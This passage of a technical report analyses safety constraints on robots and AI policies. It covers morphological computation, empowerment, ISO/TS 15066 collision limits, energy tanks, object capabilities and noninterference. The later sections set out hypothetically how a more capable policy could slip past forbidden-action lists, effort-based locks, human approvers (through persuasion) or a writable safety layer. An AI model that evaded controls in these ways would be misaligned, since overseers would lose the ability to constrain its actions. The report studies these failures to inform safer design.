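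In a deterministic simulation, the state measure equals the uncertainty about the next state given only the command. A controller whose commands closely follow the state therefore lowers the score, however weak its motor is. Each score also describes only one undisturbed way of hopping. Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues stress that morphological computation belongs to a behaviour, and even to a moment within it, so a body has no single score. The muscle hopper's 7.2 bits are not evidence of how it would move under another controller.

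### Small controllers for capable bodies

A body can also reduce the size of the controller that a behaviour needs, an idea known as cheap design. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2014) turns this idea into a theorem, starting from the fact that many policies produce the same behaviour. For instance, if the cart's supply cannot exceed 48 volts, commands of 60 and 70 volts have the same effect. Similarly, if the sensors cannot tell two situations apart, the policy must treat both alike.

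A policy that assigns probabilities to |A| actions for each of |S| sensor signals has |S|(|A| − 1) adjustable numbers. The resulting chances of moving from one world state to another may vary in far fewer independent directions. Montúfar and colleagues call the number of these directions the embodied behaviour dimension, d. They then consider a conditional restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple neural network with random outputs, whose size is its number of hidden units. The theorem states that

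|S| + d − 1

hidden units are enough to produce, as closely as desired, every behaviour that the body allows, where |S| now counts only the signals that occur in the situations of interest.

They tested the formula on a simulated six-legged robot with 12 joints. With 16 levels for each joint's sensor and motor, the network has 48 binary inputs and 48 binary outputs. To imitate every possible policy, it would need at least about 8 × 10²⁶ hidden units. For one walking gait, they counted 63 relevant signals and estimated d as 3, so the formula gives 65 units. They trained 100 networks of each size from 1 to 100 units and ran each network ten times. At close to 65 units, the best distance covered in 30 seconds approached the original gait's 20.6 metres.

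The body accounts for only part of this reduction, because much of it comes from requiring a single gait, which covers only a tiny share of the possible signals. The count of 63 also depends on discarding the rarest fifth of the recorded data, though Montúfar and colleagues chose to do this before they saw the results.

The theorem covers every behaviour the body can produce in those situations, so a network large enough to satisfy it can also produce the harmful ones, and a small controller is not necessarily a limited one. The theorem also helps an inspector, because policies that produce the same behaviour are equally safe. The inspector can check behaviours instead of policies, and there may be far fewer kinds of behaviour.

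### Learning to rely on the body

A small controller may be enough to perform a task but not to learn it. Langer and Ay (2022), in *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, simulated round agents that had to avoid the walls of a racetrack. Each had two wall sensors, four possible movements and a controller with two binary nodes. An agent that touched a wall stayed stuck until it had turned far enough that neither sensor detected a wall.

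Some agents used a model of their surroundings taken directly from experience, while others had to learn an internal model as they went. Langer and Ay also built "split" versions, in which the two controller nodes could not exchange information. They ran 1,000 random starts for each type of agent and each sensor length, with 20,000 steps per run.

| Agent | Average share of time not stuck |
|---|---|
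| Model supplied, complete controller | 33.83% |
| Model supplied, split controller | 33.69% |
| Model learned, complete controller | 15.21% |
| Model learned, split controller | 8.01% |
| Random movement | 7.95% |

Splitting the controller made almost no difference to agents with a ready-made model, but agents that had to learn one did barely better than chance. In successful learners with a complete controller, the nodes exchanged increasing amounts of information during roughly the first 400 steps, after which the exchange fell well below the level in unsuccessful learners. The successful learners' morphological computation, measured from sensor signals, ended higher than that of the unsuccessful ones (1.64 against 1.5). Langer and Ay conclude that an agent needs a more complex controller while it learns how its body and surroundings work, and can rely on them afterwards.

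The word "requires" in the title is stronger than the evidence, which comes from simulations of one task, one learning method and a controller of two bits. A few split agents did succeed, by combining the information in their internal model instead. Still, the result is a reason for caution about relying on a well-designed body to make a very simple policy sufficient. That policy may be the end product of a more complex learner, which also has to be safe while it learns.

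### The most that an agent could do

Every measure so far describes actions that an agent took. Empowerment describes what its actions could achieve. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what it later senses:

E = max over p(a) of I(S′; A)

The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing actions, so the value does not depend on the agent's policy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore treats it as a property of the interface between agent and environment. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. An agent on an open grid that can stay put or move in four directions has log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, for one step. In a dead end with a single exit, it can only stay or leave, so it has one bit.

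Because empowerment is a maximum over the ways an agent could choose its actions, it can reflect options that an average would barely register. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent chooses evenly among all 100, its actions carry only about 0.08 bits of information about the outcome. Its empowerment is a full bit, because it could choose the odd action half the time. This difference matters a great deal if the odd action is the dangerous one, since the average would barely reflect the agent's ability to cause harm.

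Empowerment also grows with the number of steps. In the two-state world, an agent in the safe state has an empowerment of about 0.055 bits over one step and 0.98 bits over 50, out of a possible 1 bit. Zahedi and Ay write that maximising morphological computation minimises empowerment. That does not follow in general, because their action measure uses the actions that occurred, while empowerment uses the best ones available. The policy that always pushes towards the unsafe state gets the maximum score on the action measure in a world where the agent's empowerment over 50 steps is close to its maximum.

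Better information can increase an agent's influence without any change to its body. Someone who cannot see the lamp has zero empowerment over it, because pressing the button is as likely to turn it off as on. If they can see the lamp, the same button gives them one bit. Most empowerment calculations fix the whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead lets the agent react to what it observes along the way, which can raise the calculated empowerment but never lower it.

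An agent with low empowerment can still be dangerous. Empowerment counts outcomes regardless of how bad they are, so a robot that can reach 1,000 harmless positions has about ten bits of empowerment, while a switch that can start a fire has one. The usual definition also covers only what the agent senses. If a cart has no sensor that registers the person behind it, the harm it could do to that person adds nothing to its empowerment.

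### Do bodies compute?

Some researchers reject the term morphological computation altogether. In *What Is Morphological Computation* (2017), Müller and Hoffmann argue that bodies shape behaviour but rarely compute. On the account they adopt, a physical system can serve as a computer only if someone can encode a problem in its starting state, let it run and decode the answer from its final state. A passive walker's purpose is to walk, and it produces no abstract result for anyone to decode. Müller and Hoffmann compare it to the spinning governor that regulates a steam engine, which is not a computer even though a computer could replace it.

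"What Is Morphological Computation? On How the Body Contributes to Cognition and Control" sorts the usual examples into three groups. In the first, the body makes control easier, as with gecko feet and passive walkers. In the second, it makes perception easier. The light-sensitive cells in a housefly's eye, for example, are unevenly spaced, which compensates for a trigonometric factor in judging distance. In the third group, which is rare, the body itself computes, as when researchers feed signals into a network of masses and springs and train a simple readout to extract the result of a calculation.

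*The body is not there to compute* (Hoffmann, 2025) repeats the objection and extends it to information measures, which usually require researchers to divide continuous motion into discrete steps and bins, and are at best an indirect guide to good design. Hoffmann prefers dynamical systems theory, which McGeer used to explain why the walker stays up.

*Intelligence as Computation* (2024) argues that a processor chip also calculates through its physical structure, so anyone who credits the body's form with sensing and control should accept that body and brain both compute. Müller and Hoffmann object to views of this kind because the word "compute" no longer distinguishes anything if it applies to every physical process.

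If Müller and Hoffmann are right, the safety question barely changes. The cart's gearing limits its speed whether or not we call that computation, and the measures still describe statistical influence. But designers would have to give up the idea that they can move part of a fixed amount of computation out of the policy and into the body, leaving the policy with less to get wrong. A body that makes walking easy, for example, can still leave every decision about where to walk to the policy.

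Hoffmann's preference for dynamical systems theory has more practical consequences for safety, because the theory describes which states a machine can reach and which ones it returns to after a disturbance. In the two-state world, it is enough to know that one action can lead from the safe state to the unsafe one, and we can't infer that from either 0.76 or 0.05 bits.

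## Limits that hold for every policy

Engineers can sometimes show, before anyone has chosen a policy, that no action leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. The most detailed work of this kind concerns limits on the speed, force and energy of robots that share a workspace with people. In computer security, the limits apply to what a program can reach and where information can flow.

### Every action or some action

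Let S be the set of safe states, S₀ the permitted starting states and A(s) the actions that the body allows in state s. The guarantee is that from every state in S₀, every sequence of allowed actions keeps the system inside S. There are far too many sequences to check separately, so engineers look for a set K that contains S₀, lies inside S and has no exit:

p(next state outside K | s, a) = 0 for every s in K and every a in A(s)

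A system that starts in K is still in K after one step, so the same condition covers the second step and every step after it. Mathematicians call K an invariant set.

A viable set guarantees much less: from each of its states, at least one way of acting keeps the system inside the set, but others may not. *Optimal Control of a SIR Epidemic With ICU Constraints and Target Objectives* (2021) defines both kinds of set for epidemic control, and the definitions differ only in whether every control must keep the system inside or just one. According to *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach*, the two coincide when each starting state has a single possible future. A passive walker on a fixed slope meets this condition because it has no actions to choose between.

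Suppose the delivery cart's brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second every second. From a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, it needs v²/(2 × 2), or 0.49 metres, to stop. The states in which the cart is at least its stopping distance from an open staircase form a viable set, since it can always brake in time, but not an invariant set, since a policy can keep driving. A cart moving at walking pace 0.3 metres from the edge has not yet fallen, but no policy can prevent the fall. Heim and Spröwitz find such states by elimination. They start with all state-action pairs that avoid failure for one step, delete those that lead to a state with no pairs left, and repeat until nothing changes.

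Removing actions can turn a viable set into an invariant one. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) defines a control constraint as a set of state-action pairs, each leading to a state that also has a pair in the set. Any policy confined to that set avoids failure. A filter on the cart could override any command that would bring the cart closer to the stairs than its stopping distance.

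Designers cannot remove actions at will, because not every subset of the viable pairs is a control constraint. If the hospital bans hard braking to protect glassware, for example, the filter must keep a longer distance from the stairs, because every approach relied on a hard stop. The filter also depends on the edge sensor, the brakes and the grip of the floor, whereas the top speed on level ground depends only on the motor, its gearing and its supply voltage.

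### A speed limit from a pain threshold

ISO/TS 15066 is a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for industrial robots that work next to people. One of its modes, power and force limiting, allows a moving robot to touch someone if force and pressure stay below limits based on the onset of pain or minor injury. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the resulting speed limit from a simple collision model.

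The robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part is a mass m_H at rest, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, v*. Momentum stays constant, so

m_R v = (m_R + m_H) v*

The kinetic energy lost by that moment is in the spring:

½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) v*² = ½ μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Engineers call μ the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force F holds energy F²/(2k). Setting this equal to ½ μv² gives the highest permitted speed:

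v_max = F_max / √(μk)

For a hand, the specification's body table, which Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce, gives a force of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 0.6 kilograms. Germany's statutory accident insurers list the same force and stiffness in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), and double the force for a brief impact, to 280 newtons. For a robot with an effective mass of 3 kilograms,

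μ = (3 × 0.6) / 3.6 = 0.5 kg

v_max = 280 / √(0.5 × 75,000) ≈ 1.4 m/s

At this speed the robot has about 3.1 joules of kinetic energy, but only 0.52 joules go into compressing the hand, because the hand moves away when hit. Doubling the robot's mass would lower the limit by only about 4%, because the hand is much lighter than the robot.

Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, consider the formula too cautious, partly because its official derivation assumes that robot and hand do not rebound. Zanella and colleagues answer that rebound does not matter because the force peaks when the spring is most compressed, before any rebound. They are right within the spring model, although real tissue may also absorb some energy before the peak.

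### What a policy can still change

This calculation assumes that the hand is free to recoil. If the robot traps it against a table, the hand behaves like an infinitely heavy object and μ rises to the robot's full 3 kilograms. With the 140-newton limit for lasting contact, the permitted speed drops to 0.30 metres per second. ISO/TS 15066 applies the same 140-newton limit to such contacts but keeps the hand's mass at 0.6 kilograms, which gives a permitted speed of 0.72 metres per second. In the spring model, a robot hitting a trapped hand at this speed would exert about 340 newtons, which exceeds even the limit for brief impacts. Zanella and colleagues also conclude that the ISO method may underestimate the risk when a person cannot recoil.

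The derivation also assumes that no outside force acts during the impact, but a policy can keep the motors pushing. A steady push of 100 newtons raises the peak force on a free hand only from 280 to about 297 newtons, but for a trapped hand struck at 0.30 metres per second it raises the peak from 140 to about 270 newtons. A speed limit alone therefore does not bound the force for every policy. DGUV lists safe monitoring of force or torque as a normal requirement alongside safe monitoring of speed.

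A robot's effective mass changes with the arm's posture and direction of motion, so it depends partly on the policy. The ISO approximation adds the load to half the mass of the moving parts. According to Zanella and colleagues, this estimate is usually too high but can be too low in some postures. A guarantee for every policy must therefore assume the worst posture the arm can reach.

Under a DGUV testing rule, testers may not count any limit on speed or force that lacks the status of a safety function, even if the program happens to move gently. They must switch such limits off or assume the greatest possible force, speed and range.

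The pain thresholds are less certain than the mechanics. The pressure limits come from tests on 100 people and are set at the third quartile of the results. If that term has its usual meaning, about three in four of the people tested would begin to feel pain at or below the limit. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications, and the practice of doubling them for short impacts also comes from earlier literature. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute that has tested impacts and pinching on more than 100 people and is proposing its own limits as successors, describes the existing limits as preliminary and never verified on human subjects. That description fits the force limits but is too broad for the pressure limits. Even if the speed limit holds for every policy, it may therefore not protect every person from pain.

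A robot that cannot tell which part of a person it might hit has to assume it will hit the most sensitive part, normally the face. Zanella and colleagues calculated that one commercial arm could often move more than ten times faster than under worst-case assumptions if it had full knowledge of posture, body part and the chance of trapping someone. The extra speed depends on perception, so each gain adds another possible point of failure.

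### A blade in the gripper

A small contact area concentrates force, so the specification also limits pressure. On the back of the non-dominant hand, the most sensitive point listed for hands, DGUV allows 190 newtons per square centimetre for lasting contact and twice that for an impact. The impact pressure limit is stricter than the 280-newton impact force limit when the contact area is smaller than 280/380, or about 0.74 square centimetres.

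Suppose the same robot holds a blade whose edge touches a strip of skin 2 centimetres long and 0.1 millimetres wide. The contact area is 0.02 square centimetres, and the permitted force falls to 380 × 0.02 = 7.6 newtons.

| Contact with a 3 kg robot | Reduced mass | Permitted force | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand, blunt gripper | 0.5 kg | 280 N | 1.4 m/s |
| Trapped hand, blunt gripper | 3 kg | 140 N | 0.30 m/s |
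| Face, blunt gripper | 1.8 kg | 65 N | 0.18 m/s |
| Free hand, blade | 0.5 kg | 7.6 N | 0.04 m/s |

A knife moving at four centimetres per second is still unsafe, because a real blade cuts skin, whereas the model treats skin as a spring that the blade compresses. ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on the surface of such a robot, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. The last row mainly shows how far outside the conditions for its speed limit a robot can be when it carries a tool.

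Roberta Nelson Shea, of the manufacturer Universal Robots, raised the same problem when introducing the specification, asking in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* whether a weak or force-limited robot that handles a knife is an acceptable collaborative application.

### Why only an application can be collaborative

Under the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for installing industrial robots, the thing to assess is the application, which includes the robot, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. The British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), explains that the standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Developers can design, verify and validate an application as collaborative, but not a robot on its own.

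The same arm can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. BSI contrasts a small, harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large, harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. Zanella and colleagues add that people may believe a collaborative robot is safe by design and then take too few precautions. The revision moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into the standard, including the collision limits for impact and clamping.

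A new task program may change how hard the robot presses and where, so DGUV lists a change of program among the reasons for inspecting those loads again. Reinspection is manageable for a factory robot that repeats one task for months. But a general-purpose robot that follows spoken instructions in effect receives a new program with each request, and nobody can repeat the measurements every time. Its developers would have to rely on limits that hold for every program it might run, or restrict the requests it accepts.

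The standard also gained cybersecurity requirements, since someone who can alter a robot's settings can alter its limits. It covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, but not household, medical or other public uses. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the European Union published references to the revised standards on 7 September 2026, so a machine that complies with the standards is now presumed to meet the relevant EU safety requirements.

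### Passivity and the energy tank

The collision formula gives a permitted speed, but something still has to enforce it. One approach is to limit the energy that a policy can put into the robot. It builds on passivity, the property that a system never gives out more energy than it has stored or received:

E(t) − E(0) ≤ energy supplied from outside between times 0 and t

*On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (Califano, Rashad and colleagues, 2022) requires the passivity inequality to hold for every possible input. An unpowered arm satisfies it, since springs, joints and weights can store or waste energy but cannot create it. A powered arm may not, because its motors draw on an outside supply. Engineers therefore try to make the combined arm and controller passive towards whatever touches them. Contact with any passive object is then stable. If the robot is not passive, there is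 always some passive object that would make contact unstable.

An energy tank is a number in the control software that represents an energy budget. In the version by Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, each control step works as follows:

1. The policy requests a force or torque.
2. The software multiplies the request by the arm's current speed to get the power p, ignoring its sign.
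3. It multiplies the command by a factor γ, the smallest of 1, P_max/p and E/(pΔt). Here P_max is the power cap, E the energy left in the tank and Δt the length of the step.
4. It subtracts the energy spent, γpΔt, from the tank.

Suppose the tank holds 2 joules, the cap is 10 watts, each step lasts 0.01 seconds and the policy keeps requesting 50 watts. The cap sets γ to 10/50, so the software scales each command to a fifth of its original size. Each step uses 0.2 × 50 × 0.01 = 0.1 joules, so the tank is empty after 20 steps, or 0.2 seconds. From then on γ is zero and the policy's commands have no effect.

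The policy could have requested 50 watts or 5,000 without getting more than 2 joules. Benzi and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for a tank that can also take energy back. If nothing outside pushes the robot, its kinetic energy H and the tank's energy T have a constant sum:

H(t) = H(0) + T(0) − T(t) ≤ H(0) + T(0)

The proof requires that the tank never go below empty, but it assumes nothing about the policy's commands. If an arm starts from rest and behaves like a 3-kilogram mass, 2 joules can accelerate it to at most 1.15 metres per second, which is below the limit for a free hand.

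The power cap protects people less than it seems to, because it limits only how fast the motors add energy. The arm can release that energy much faster when it hits something. In the spring model, an arm carrying 2 joules would deliver them to a trapped hand in about 10 milliseconds, at an average of 200 watts, and the force would peak at almost 550 newtons. The hand can absorb only 0.13 joules before the force exceeds the 140-newton limit, so this tank holds about 15 times too much energy.

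Benzi and colleagues fill the tank based on how much energy the nearest body part can absorb. Zanella and colleagues object that this limit assumes the person cannot move and slows the robot unnecessarily. Their objection is fair in open space, but a guarantee that holds for every policy needs the stricter limit wherever the robot could trap someone.

Passivity alone guarantees very little, because a tank holding 10,000 joules is just as passive as one holding 2. Califano and colleagues therefore warn against confusing passivity with safety. As long as the tank is well filled and no separate power cap applies, every command passes through unchanged. In *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023) propose estimating a task's minimum energy while a policy learns the task in simulation. A tank filled with slightly more than that would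 run dry only when the robot departed from normal operation, so an empty tank could also serve as an alarm.

Tasks that need a continuous supply of energy, such as powered walking, are harder because a separate supervisor has to refill the energy tank, which breaks passivity. If the policy can obtain refills by asking, the energy limit depends on how well the supervisor judges the requests.

### What the energy sum leaves out

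The tank counts only the energy that passes through the motors, which may be a small part of the energy that an action releases. A robot that takes a 2-kilogram load from a shelf one metre high can drop it while drawing almost no energy from the tank. The load then hits the floor, or someone's foot, with about 20 joules, ten times the tank's whole budget. Pressing a machine's switch also takes far less than a joule, however much energy the machine then releases.

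Energy can also enter the robot from outside. Benzi and colleagues point out that a person who pushes the arm in its direction of motion can take it over the limit, and they add a simulated damper to remove the excess. Lowering a heavy load can refill a tank that takes energy back, so designers often set a maximum level and discard any energy above it.

A robot may still be moving when its energy tank runs empty. The rule of Huang and colleagues counts braking as energy use, so taken literally it would also block a braking command, and the robot would need a separate brake. Califano and colleagues describe a switch that reconnects the controller whenever energy flows back into the tank, as it does when the motors brake.

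No energy limit can distinguish appropriate actions from inappropriate ones. In a related argument about language-model agents, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single layer can certify a plan's intent, its fit with the surroundings and the safety of its motion, because the facts needed for each become available at different stages.

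The tank is software, and its guarantee depends on correct measurements. The method in *Learning passive policies* can compute the energy spent in each step exactly, but only if the torque stays constant during the step and a sensor at each motor measures the movement correctly. If the sensors registered half the true movement, a 2-joule tank would release 4 joules. The policy must also be unable to change the tank's level, power cap or the sensor readings the tank uses. Huang and colleagues write that their layer ensures passivity "regardless of the policy", which is true only if the policy cannot rewrite the layer.

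### Least privilege and object capabilities

Keeping a policy away from such settings is a problem of computer security. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege, under which a program should run with only the access rights its job requires. The cart's route planner, for instance, has to read a map and request a speed, but it does not have to write to the file that contains the speed limit.

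Ordinary operating systems apply the principle loosely. A program usually runs with all the permissions of the person who started it and can try to open any file by name. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file and let users choose where to put its debugging output. When a user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and a file name doesn't show whose permission is being used.

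Object capabilities solve this by combining the name with the permission. A program can use a resource only if it holds a reference to that resource, and programs cannot forge references. A program must start with the reference, create the resource, or receive the reference from another program that holds it. In Hardy's case, the user would have had to pass the compiler a reference to the billing file, which the user did not have.

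This rule allows a proof of the same form as the one for invariant sets. If no chain of references connects the planner to the speed-limit setting, no sequence of actions can create one, because programs can pass references only along existing ones. This holds whatever code the planner runs, as long as the hardware and the system's trusted core enforce the rule. The seL4 microkernel, discussed earlier, controls access with capabilities of this kind.

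Useful systems seldom separate their parts so completely. The planner has to send its request to a motor controller, which may hold a reference to the speed limit. Engineers then have to check that the controller never passes this reference on and never changes the limit at the planner's request. They still don't need to inspect the planner, which may be a large neural network that nobody can verify.

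A go-between can also enforce a budget. For example, a payment program could hold the only reference to a bank account and let a purchasing agent spend at most 100 dollars in total and 10 dollars an hour. The total limit corresponds to the energy in the tank, and the hourly limit to its power cap. Harm is still possible within these limits, because five dollars may buy something dangerous, just as a small force may release a heavy load.

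### Noninterference

A program can also do harm by passing on what it knows. Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, rules out such flows of information. Call the confidential side of a system H and the public side L. Run the system and record everything that L observes, then delete all of H's actions and run it again. H does not interfere with L if the two records match for every possible sequence of actions:

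what L observes = what L observes without H's actions

Any program may then run on the confidential side, even one written to leak secrets, because nothing it does changes what L observes. In a deterministic system, this means H has zero empowerment over L's observations.

The same definition can also describe protecting a robot from bad instructions. If H is text from the internet and L is the part of the robot that sets its speed limits, noninterference means that no text, however cleverly written, can change those limits.

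The condition covers only the observations included in its definition, so seL4's proof does not rule out leaks through timing. It is also too strict for many useful tasks. A hospital cart that reads patients' records to decide which medicines to deliver reveals something about a patient each time it stops at a door. Its designers have to allow that flow of information as an exception, and whether the information reaches the right person on a particular delivery depends on who is in the room.

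## Whether constraints keep up with capability or replace aligned goals

A proof that covers every policy also covers policies more capable than today's, as long as its assumptions stay true. Most constraints in everyday use have no such proof. A hospital might constrain its delivery cart with a list of forbidden rooms, a keypad on the medicine cupboard and a nurse who approves unusual trips. If the hospital installs a more capable policy, these measures weaken in different ways. The division below is this report's own.

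| Kind of constraint | Example with the cart | What greater capability changes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Gearing that caps the speed | The limit stays, but the policy can find more harm to do within it |
| List of forbidden actions | A file of rooms the cart may not enter | The policy finds harmful actions that nobody listed |
| Barrier that relies on difficulty | A keypad on the medicine cupboard | Getting past the barrier takes less and less effort |
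| Barrier operated by a person | A nurse who approves unusual trips | The policy gets better at obtaining approval |

Greater capability does not itself make a policy harmful, and an aligned policy would use it to avoid accidents. The last column describes what becomes possible when the policy's goals are wrong or leave out something people care about.

### More harm inside the same limits

A physical limit fixes which outcomes the cart can bring about, and therefore also the worst of them. Let h(x) be the harm in outcome x and π(x) the chance that the policy brings x about. The average harm can never exceed the worst:

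Σ π(x) h(x) ≤ max h(x)

Suppose the cart can carry out 1,000 different sequences of movements in the next few minutes, and only one of them blocks a fire exit. A policy that picks at random blocks the exit once in 1,000 attempts on average, while one that plans ahead and whose goal happens to favour a blocked exit blocks it every time. The right-hand side is the same for both policies because the gearing and the building have not changed.

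A good safety record under a weak policy is evidence only about the outcomes that policy produces. To estimate the worst outcome the agent's body and environment allow, testers have to search for it deliberately, and a more capable policy may search better than they did.

### What a list leaves out

A list of forbidden actions stops only what its authors thought of. Suppose they missed 20 routes to some harmful outcome, and the policy finds each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it finds at least one is

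1 − (1 − p)²⁰

If a policy has a 1% chance of getting past a constraint by each of 20 independent routes, its chance of succeeding by at least one is about 18%. For a more capable policy with a 10% chance per route, it is about 88%. Designers would have to find and close 18 of the 20 routes to bring that down to 19%.

Real routes are seldom independent. Suppose they all depend on one insight, such as that the cart's map accepts new names for old rooms. If the policy has a 20% chance of having this insight, and with it finds each route half the time, each route still has a 10% chance of being found, but the chance of finding at least one is about 20% instead of 88%. For a less capable policy with only a 2% chance of having the insight, these chances fall to 1% and about 2%. The more capable policy is still about ten times as likely to find a route.

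This dependence makes failures rarer but harder to repair. A policy with the insight finds ten routes on average, so closing the one an accident revealed would leave about nine. Other patterns of dependence can raise the risk. Under any pattern, the chance of finding at least one route lies between p and 20p, capped at 100%.

In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, gave a reason to expect trouble close to whatever the list forbids. Suppose a system prefers option X, and its designers add a penalty that covers X. The next-best option may then be X′, the most similar one that escapes the penalty. For example, the cart's quickest way to the pharmacy might cross a waiting room and take 60 seconds, while going through the treatment room next door takes 62 seconds and the corridor takes 90. If the hospital forbids the waiting room, the cart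 will drive through the treatment room, because its goal is still a fast delivery.

One possible answer is to let the system generalise from example restrictions. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether an AI that has seen enough of them could infer very different ones, such as a rule against imprisoning small children. It leaves open whether enough examples exist, and whether the system might learn to manipulate the people who supply them. One commenter replies that people who patch today's systems know them well enough to write fairly general patches. Another cites a real case of the problem, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which found new strategies in a naval wargame after the rules changed. Learned restrictions may well work better than a fixed list, but they are part of the policy, so this answer relies on alignment.

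The list can also name what the system may do and block everything else. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a blog post, describes a hypothetical system whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". However capable the model becomes, it can only choose between these two labels, although harm is still possible if someone connects them to a dangerous machine. Useful systems need broader permissions. A single entry such as "run a program" or "send an email" covers an enormous number of different acts, and whoever writes the list cannot foresee them any better than before.

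### How many responses a guard needs

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), worked out in the 1950s how varied a regulator's responses have to be. Suppose no single response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. Then

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

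If a cart has 200 distinct manoeuvres and a guard has ten distinct responses, Ashby's law of requisite variety implies that at least 20 different outcomes remain possible. A more capable policy has more manoeuvres, so a guard who counters each one separately needs more responses to keep up.

The best reply to the law is that its opening condition does not always hold. With a single "response", a wall turns many manoeuvres into the same outcome, a cart stopped at the wall. Ashby himself gave a tortoise's shell as an example of a passive block. The law is therefore an argument against supervising a capable system case by case, but not against constraints in general. It also counts outcomes without regard to harm, so 20 remaining outcomes may all be acceptable.

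### Barriers that only cost effort

A four-digit keypad has 10,000 possible codes. Trying them all at one every ten seconds takes almost 28 hours, which is enough to discourage most people. That wouldn't deter a policy that can work the keypad all night, and a more capable policy might guess that the code is somebody's birthday. If the lock instead shuts down after five attempts, a policy with no information about a randomly chosen code has at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing it, however fast or patient the policy is. The second lock holds up better because it relies on an attempt limit and a secret code, but it still fails if the policy can read the code off a note on the wall.

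How long a barrier of this kind lasts depends on how fast capability grows. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the example of the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A barrier that today's system cannot pass may therefore offer little safety margin. Progress in the physical world may well be slower, though, because Go has clear rules and a simulator that exactly matches the game.

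*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests largely because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. This need is a constraint that protects whole societies, and no one had to design it. If machines become cheaper than people in nearly every role, the constraint disappears, even if no AI system ever breaks a rule or seeks power. For example, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous.

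Kulveit and colleagues also expect the losses to reinforce one another, since companies that gain from replacing workers can use the money to influence politics and culture. The best reply is that people could replace the lost dependence on people with explicit rules, such as voting rights and ownership of the machines. They would have to establish these rules while they still had the influence to insist on them.

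### Barriers that people operate

The nurse who approves the cart's unusual trips can weigh circumstances that no list covers, but can also be wrong or give in to a persuasive request. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems and skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten statements about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders could win cash prizes, and the debaters chose the topics and had paid time to prepare.

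| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with an unrelated chat | The AI systems' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same group of debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

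The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

The AI normally sent replies of almost 300 words within a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about 55 words per message and a delay of about 92 seconds, similar to a debater's pace, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. They conclude that the AI's advantage came mostly from how much information it gave, and participants could hardly tell when that information was inaccurate.

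For a hospital, this suggests that limiting the AI to short, slow messages would make the nurse harder to persuade. However, the slower AI was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater. The experiment also set message length through the AI's instructions, which a different policy might ignore. The messaging system would have to enforce the limit for it to hold for every policy.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is less reassuring for a human gatekeeper, whom an AI has to persuade only once. On the other hand, participants had no duty to refuse anything. A nurse with written rules and a colleague to consult might be much harder to persuade than someone taking a survey.

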